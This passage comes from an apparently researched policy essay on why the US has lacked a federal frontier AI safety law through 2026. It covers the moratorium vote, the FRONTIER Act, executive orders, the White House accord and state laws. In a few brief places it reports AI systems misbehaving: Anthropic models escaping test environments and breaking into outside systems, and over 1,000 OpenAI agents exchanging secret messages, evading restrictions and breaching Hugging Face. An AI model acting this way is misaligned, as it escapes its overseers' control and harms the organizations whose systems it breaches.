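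The bill was moving under a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass some measures with a simple majority, so Republicans didn't need any Democratic votes. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, and that it was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

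Blackburn, Blumenthal's partner on the Kids Online Safety Act, was one of the obstacles. She reached a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some kinds of state law, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, but then decided the exemptions were too weak. In MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she says that "we can't block states" from protecting their citizens until Congress passes its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

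She and Maria Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted it 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. Cruz voted for it too, but blamed the moratorium's defeat on opponents including China and California's governor. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* pointed out that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also objected.

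The count overstates the opposition. After the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from going on record for it, and some still wanted Congress to override state laws. But the vote showed that they couldn't get a ban through the Senate by itself, even when they needed only a simple majority.

Cantwell said the result would let senators work together on a new federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The bargain still available was for Congress to write national safety rules in exchange for the states giving up some of their own.

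### Why each side could prefer no bill

For people who want strict rules, a weak federal law that displaces state laws can be worse than no federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's S.B. 53, for example, requires safety disclosures and reports of serious incidents, and protects employees who report wrongdoing. If Congress replaced these state laws with a weaker federal one, the public would lose protections that the states couldn't easily restore.

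Many companies and Republicans have the opposite worry. A federal law that leaves states free to regulate AI would give developers one more set of rules to follow and wouldn't stop California from adding another next year. They may prefer to wait for a Congress that offers them a single standard.

Each side therefore has an acceptable fallback. But whenever a large state passes a strong law, supporters of regulation have more to lose from preemption and can demand more in exchange for it. Companies also have more reason to make concessions, which fits OpenAI's shift in 2026 toward supporting mandatory federal evaluations.

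Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to deal with safety now and leave preemption for later. He argues that the feared patchwork of state laws is mostly hypothetical, because a few large states are in effect setting a national standard, and notes that more than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal efforts to override their laws. Postponing preemption would remove the most divisive part of a bill, but that is also the part many Republicans and companies want, and Knapp doesn't explain what would persuade those Republicans to vote for the rest.

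The dispute over preemption became important only after Congress had left frontier AI safety to the states for a couple of years. It can't explain what happened in 2023, when the states had no frontier safety laws to displace.

### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In its opening, he says he had already revoked Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

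The order tried to pressure states indirectly, because a president can't cancel state laws by executive order. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful answers. It also put conditions on some federal money, including broadband grants, and called for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws.

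The order called for Congress to pass a statute meant to reduce the burden on AI companies. It exempted child safety laws from the proposed preemption, which dealt with part of Blackburn's complaint, but it offered much less to supporters of strict safety rules. If the government won its lawsuits, those supporters would lose some state laws and get nothing in return, so they had some reason to compromise early. They could also conclude that the administration wanted preemption far more than a safety standard.

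### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, who had led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write a bargain that both parties could accept. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, supported by two more members from each party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that a policy lasts only if both parties write it.

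The safety rules covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), these companies would have to:

- publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and follow them;
- report safety incidents to federal and state regulators;
- submit to outside audits;
- hire a licensed private organization to keep assessing whether their safety measures were good enough;
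- refrain from punishing employees who exposed wrongdoing.

The draft defined a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system on $100 million a year, nearly seven times its existing budget of $15 million.

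In exchange, the states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on matters such as privacy, civil rights and defective products. Trahan's office said the three states' frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the national rules, but state legislatures could not have strengthened them.

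The three-year limit was meant to keep Congress involved, since lawmakers would have to renew the preemption or let it lapse. The limit didn't satisfy Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). He told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

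The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group, rejected the draft the same day, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labor groups also opposed it.

Republican support wasn't secure either. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the draft contained many of them. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that neither sponsor held a leadership position on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so they would have to persuade others to take up their bill.

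### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties as a company gets bigger, measured by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

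| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; have a yearly audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks |
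| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

A startup that had spent $600 million and trained one model above the threshold would only have to publish a report and disclose incidents. The biggest companies would have to do the most, which partly answers the objection that regulation protects them.

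The bill would license only the private organizations that check the largest developers. A new Commerce Department official would issue the licenses and could revoke them for poor work. Models wouldn't need a license. A company that followed the reporting and safety rules could release its model unless the government intervened.

The license holders would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the safety review that Gary Marcus proposed in 2023, except that the developer would hire a private organization to do it, and the model could go on sale before the review was finished.

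An organization that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new findings. A company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could face $450 million in penalties for a single violation, at the maximum rate of $10 million a day.

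The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas the company would bear the burden of proof under a licensing system. The emergency power therefore works better for a danger that someone has already noticed than for one that nobody has tested for.

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt less state law than the June draft. It would prevent states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The June draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, but that law now appeared likely to survive. However, the FRONTIER Act dropped the three-year limit, so its preemption would last until Congress changed the law.

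### Who supported it, and what they still disliked

Several people who had criticized the draft praised the revision, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected their comments in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked its light touch and single federal standard.

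Some supporters had a stake in this approach. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for creating a market for such verification. But AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, agreed with critics that state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Carson made the same objection in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The preemption would take effect immediately, but he expected the market for private verifiers to take years to develop. The bill gives officials 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Until some verifiers were licensed, the largest companies would have none to hire, and states could not fill the gap with their own audit requirements.

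He also objected that the companies would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. An outside organization might disagree with the decision but could not block the release.

The FRONTIER Act also left out the draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could tell the government about a dangerous model, but the bill would not protect them if their company fired them for it. Congress could fix this by restoring the earlier text. The timing of preemption is harder to fix, because a delay that reassures California would leave companies following state rules for longer.

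LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and to the Science Committee for the parts it handles. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

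### Trahan's revision

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Her new version would preserve stronger state laws, making the federal rules a minimum. It still would not require a general license for AI models.

The change addresses Carson's complaint about a ceiling. It came about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers for the next Congress, when they had less reason to accept preemption in exchange for a bill. But companies would again face different rules in different states, which Houchin and Hammond had hoped the bill would prevent. Trahan may need to replace any Republican supporters she loses, and even in the new Congress she will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a Trump veto.

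## Did voluntary promises and executive orders take the place of a statute?

A president can ask companies for promises or sign an executive order without Congress's approval. Two presidents have done both for frontier AI since July 2023, and three states have passed their own laws. These measures covered some of what a federal law might have, so members of Congress may have felt that somebody else was already dealing with the problem.

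### The promises of 2023

On July 21, 2023, nine weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

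The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt, as it would have been under Altman's plan. The companies agreed to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but nobody set a standard for passing, and the companies didn't promise to withhold a model that did badly.

Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined the voluntary commitments on September 12, the day Brad Smith endorsed licensing in the Senate. The White House and the companies presented the commitments as a stopgap. A White House fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, described them as something to do "now" while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies had said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on much the same subjects came into force.

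Apple signed the voluntary commitments in July 2024. By then, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) was calling them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", which made them sound more permanent.

The FTC might have treated a broken promise as deception. But the promise to test models did not specify how many tests a company had to run or how good they had to be, so it would have been hard to prove that a company had broken it.

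### What Biden's order required

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 went further because part of it was compulsory. To get information from companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect it for national defense. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, one of the order's principles was that AI safety requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".

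Anyone developing a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its training plans, and how it was protecting the training from spies and thieves;
- who owned the model's weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of safety tests in which experts tried to make the model do dangerous things.

The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

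The order required developers to share their test results but not to pass the tests. Even if a developer reported that its new model could help someone design a pathogen, the order gave officials no power to keep the model off the market. The report would have given officials early warning, which they could have used to prepare defenses or ask the company to wait.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after the duty to report began.

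Trump could revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress. If Congress had put the same reporting duty in a statute, he would have needed a bill to repeal it, and the 53 Republican senators would have needed at least seven more votes to end a filibuster. The Democrats could probably have blocked the repeal even after losing the White House and both chambers.

A president who opposes a statute can also weaken it, as Trump's delays in enforcing the TikTok law show. But that law remained in place, so a later president could enforce it without new legislation.

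### The review that Trump postponed

Sixteen months after ending the reporting duty Biden had imposed, Trump was ready to sign an order that would let the government examine powerful models before their release. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, 2026, then canceled it. According to Lennett, the cancellation followed a night of pressure from people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

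The order Trump canceled allowed for a longer voluntary review than the order he eventually signed. Developers could have chosen to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* notes that the draft expressly ruled out licensing, preclearance, and civil or criminal penalties.

The day before the planned ceremony, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would also postpone deciding what to do if the vetting found a problem with a model.

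Trump also faced pressure to sign the order from Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders, who wanted more oversight of frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that even a draft this deferential to the industry "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

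Trump signed a revised order on June 2, with the review period cut to 30 days. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process works like this:

- Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, or help with them.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
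- A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that, for example, the operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses early.

A developer that declines faces no consequences. The order also states that this section does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, it might not cover a model that is harmless to computers but very good at designing biological viruses.

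Unlike Biden's order, which compelled companies to report, Trump's June order invites them to cooperate. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the June order as bringing policy "full circle". But Trump's order offers the government access to the model itself, which can reveal more than a company's report on its own tests.

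Trump's AI cyber executive order may have changed little in practice. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The order mostly extended this practice to more agencies. Goryachev, a blogger, quotes an official summary from August saying that the government had completed the framework on time and was discussing next steps with industry.

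Lawmakers and analysts disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement was. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought it was not really voluntary, and that open-ended orders would give officials more ways to control AI developers. The government does have informal leverage. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, and the two had fallen out because the company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A licensing law could at least list the grounds on which officials may refuse a company a license, and let the company appeal.

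### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not machines smarter than people. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that it is Trump's preferred term for AI.

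Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

- Internal controls. Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team. It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
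- An external auditor. An independent outsider assesses the controls as well.
- A board committee. Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The mention of models breaking into systems followed recent disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and then gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

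The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

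The accord originally had no deadlines. In October the government's new AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

On December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December, release a much more powerful model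 in January and read the audit in the summer without missing any of the agreed dates.

Altman's 2023 plan would have given the findings of outside audits to an agency that could revoke a company's license, while under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board.

### Three states with binding rules

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed S.B. 53 a year after vetoing S.B. 1047 and exactly a year before Trump signed the accord. The law has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or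 serious injury.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That isn't much for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the law lets the state punish a developer for ignoring its own safety plan even if no one has been hurt. In 2024, Anthropic had asked the state to avoid this kind of enforcement.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Most of its requirements take effect in January 2027.

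The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The bill still didn't require a license, because a company wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to release a model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's.

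Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside audits, which California's law doesn't. These audits resemble the accord's, but a developer can't choose to stop having them.

All three laws face threats that ordinary state laws do not. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has been considering bills to preempt them. For now, they are the closest thing the United States has to a frontier AI safety statute.

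| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Test new models, protect weights, publish limitations | Nobody directly; perhaps the FTC if a company deceived the public | Each company, for itself | No |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Report training, security and test results | Commerce Department | The president; Trump did in 2025 | No |
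| Trump's order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers that choose to take part | Agencies offer a review of up to 30 days | The president, over agencies only | Any president | No |
| Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Nobody directly | Each company, for itself | No |
| California's S.B. 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on models and incidents | State attorney general | State legislature; Congress, by preemption | No |
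| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | State legislature; Congress, by preemption | No |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Frontier developers | Safety duties, including outside audits | State officials | State legislature; Congress, by preemption | No |

### Did Congress wait because of them?

Most of the prominent lawmakers who commented on these measures still argued for legislation. This suggests the measures did not relieve the pressure on Congress, since some members would probably then have cited them as a reason to wait. Schumer welcomed Biden's order but said Congress had to build on it with legislation, and Biden himself, on the day he signed it, asked Congress to act. Thune saw another reason for a statute in the possibility that a later president might reverse the order, and Hawley wanted one so that the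 Trump administration's informal testing would continue.

One of the substitutes for a statute, the US AI Safety Institute, led to a bill. The Biden administration had created the institute without waiting for Congress, and Young and Cantwell tried to protect it by writing it into law.

This evidence is incomplete, because a senator who worried less after hearing that 15 companies had promised to test their models had no reason to say so publicly. Most members of Congress said little about frontier AI, and some may have assumed that the White House was handling it.

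Trump's revocation of the executive order in January 2025 is a better test of whether the order took the place of a statute, because it ended the only federal duty to report on frontier models. If the order had been holding back demand for a statute, that demand should have grown afterward, but a statute came no closer. The House spent the spring trying to suspend state AI laws, and the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced eight months after the revocation attracted few sponsors. The test is imperfect because the election that returned Trump to office also gave Republicans control of Congress.

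Companies were more willing than lawmakers to offer cooperation in place of binding duties. OpenAI did so in 2024 when it opposed California's S.B. 1047, but the legislature passed the bill anyway. It did so again in 2025 when it sought relief from state rules, but the president to whom it made that offer already opposed strict rules.

Biden's order probably affected Congress in a different way, by making modest bills look partisan. Cruz could not have attacked the AI Safety Institute bill as an extension of Biden's approach if Congress had created the institute first. He might well have objected anyway, because he also dislikes federal testing under other names.

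The state laws seem to have increased the pressure for a federal statute, at least among companies, since a company facing three state laws has good reason to want a single federal one. On June 3, 2026, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, OpenAI (2026) listed all three laws, called Trump's order of the previous day "another important step forward", and asked the federal government to build a "durable" framework on that foundation.

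The idea that voluntary promises took the place of a statute better explains what the White House did in the fall of 2026. On the day he signed the voluntary accord, Trump rejected calls for "guardrails" and presented self-policing as the way to address the public's fears. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had more influence than anyone over which bills reached the floor, joined him at the meeting with the executives. The accord allowed both men to show they were doing something about AI safety without having to pass a law.

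The accord leaves room for a statute, stating, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Supporters of legislation can treat this as a promise of more to come, though opponents can cite "over time" as grounds for delay. Trahan released the summary of her revised FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the accord. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, told reporters that the way to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

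## Would a more urgent warning have produced a law?

Trump and the six companies signed their accord at the end of a month in which several AI executives had again asked the government to step in. That month is a good test of another explanation for the missing law, that the 2023 warnings were too vague or too early. In 2023 the executives were talking mostly about models nobody had built. If that was the problem, a more specific request, made after something had visibly gone wrong, should have done better.

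In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals that may have nothing to do with it, and elections change who is in power. A government is most likely to act when somebody brings the three together. Kingdon called the opportunity to do so a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. A bill can therefore fail even when everyone agrees about the problem, because no workable proposal exists or because the people in charge don't want one.

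Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes one thing that can open a window, the "focusing event". Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Oil spills are one of his examples. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for spills, partly over whether a federal law should override state laws. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the spill and left states free to set stricter rules.

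Even a terrible event may not produce a law. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed. Congress did pass a more modest gun law about a month after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022. The two attacks were similarly horrifying, so the outcomes probably differed because of the proposals and the politics.

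### What was stronger in 2026

By 2026 the danger was easier to point to than in 2023. That July, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, reports that the agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

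The OpenAI incident fits only part of Birkland's description. It was sudden, and it suggested that worse could follow. But nobody died, and harm to a technology company is less likely to move a senator than the deaths of children in one town. OpenAI also found out before the public did. The incident was much better evidence than anything the 2023 witnesses had, but it fits Birkland's description less well than the Exxon Valdez oil spill does.

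In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that his warning had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar fears. ABC News reported that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight.

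OpenAI's request was also more detailed than the one-sentence extinction statement. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned. They would apply to the few companies with the most capable models and would include:

- common tests and independent assessments;
- stronger cybersecurity;
- clear rules on reporting incidents;
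- shared ways to measure progress toward AI that can improve itself without human help.

Lehane also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent. If a model broke into another organization's systems, he wanted its developer to have to tell the victim promptly in writing, a requirement that would have covered Hugging Face.

The list still asked for less than Altman had in May 2023. It did not call for licensing or say that an official should be able to stop a release. Semafor reported that Altman had promoted OpenAI's proposals on Capitol Hill earlier that year, in June, when the chances of passing any AI bill in 2026 were already shrinking. By September, the company's message had changed mainly in its urgency. Lehane wrote that the greater risk was now "waiting too long" to take a first step.

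Voters seemed receptive. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A September poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

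Most of this support was not new. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found in the summer of 2025 that 67% of adults favored pausing work on AI that could outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, while 16% were opposed. Respondents also backed specific measures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published two months before the September warnings, found that 89% wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In the same survey, 80% would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk, which is closer to licensing.

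So Congress had public support to act. But the October poll found that few people thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither party had an obvious political reward for passing a law. Trump opposed new rules even though two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI.

### Trump and Johnson refused

On September 14 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Dick Durbin had noticed the same oddity in 2023 but welcomed it, while Trump found it suspicious.

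Mike Johnson was milder but reached the same conclusion. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies the next day, according to Roll Call. He added that the companies could slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Most of the proposals in Congress were not moratoriums, and OpenAI had not asked for one.

Johnson's answer was close to final because Congress had little time left to legislate before the November 3 elections. It was still on its summer break when OpenAI published its request, and the House planned to leave again on about September 18 and not return until after the elections. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). They conceded that people might disagree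 about how to regulate AI but said Congress had to act. By September 16, the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

One working week is very little time to write a law on frontier AI, but the lack of time was partly Johnson's choice, since a speaker who wanted an AI bill could have kept members in Washington. The House passed the TikTok bill eight days after its introduction because its leaders wanted it passed.

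Senate Republicans also showed little urgency. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15. Asked about the prospects for regulation, Rick Scott of Florida pointed out that Congress had not passed a budget and said, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a theory close to Birkland's. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said. Solender makes a similar point about the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, computer chips and guns after the attack on the Capitol and during the pandemic. But the president also wanted to sign those bills.

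### The talks that came closest

The most promising bill in September came from three senators who were well placed to advance it. John Thune controlled the Senate's schedule, Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar brought Democratic support. Gold's sources called their proposal the only one with a chance before 2027.

Its terms were surprisingly strong for a bill with Cruz's name on it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

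Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators might also enforce the duty by letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. If a company had a model that could help design a pathogen, the secretary could ask what the company had done about it and might be able to stop the release if the answer was inadequate. Like Romney's 2024 bill, the draft would give officials a veto rather than create a licensing system. Cruz, who had spent the previous year attacking prior approval, was now negotiating over a power to keep models off the market.

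The senators had nearly reached an agreement on the bill in July, before the September warnings. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold. LaCasse (2026) wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, but Coxon can't have started talks that were already under way in July, though he may have given them new energy.

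Anthropic's objections in July were about how the law would work. It wanted the law to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions. So one of the companies that had warned most seriously about AI helped delay the Senate's most promising bill. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company can want a strong law and dislike a particular power in it, but it shows that agreeing on a warning does little to settle what a law should say.

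The disagreements changed little after the warnings. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the talks' firmest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Republicans put more weight on the industry's role in setting any standard.

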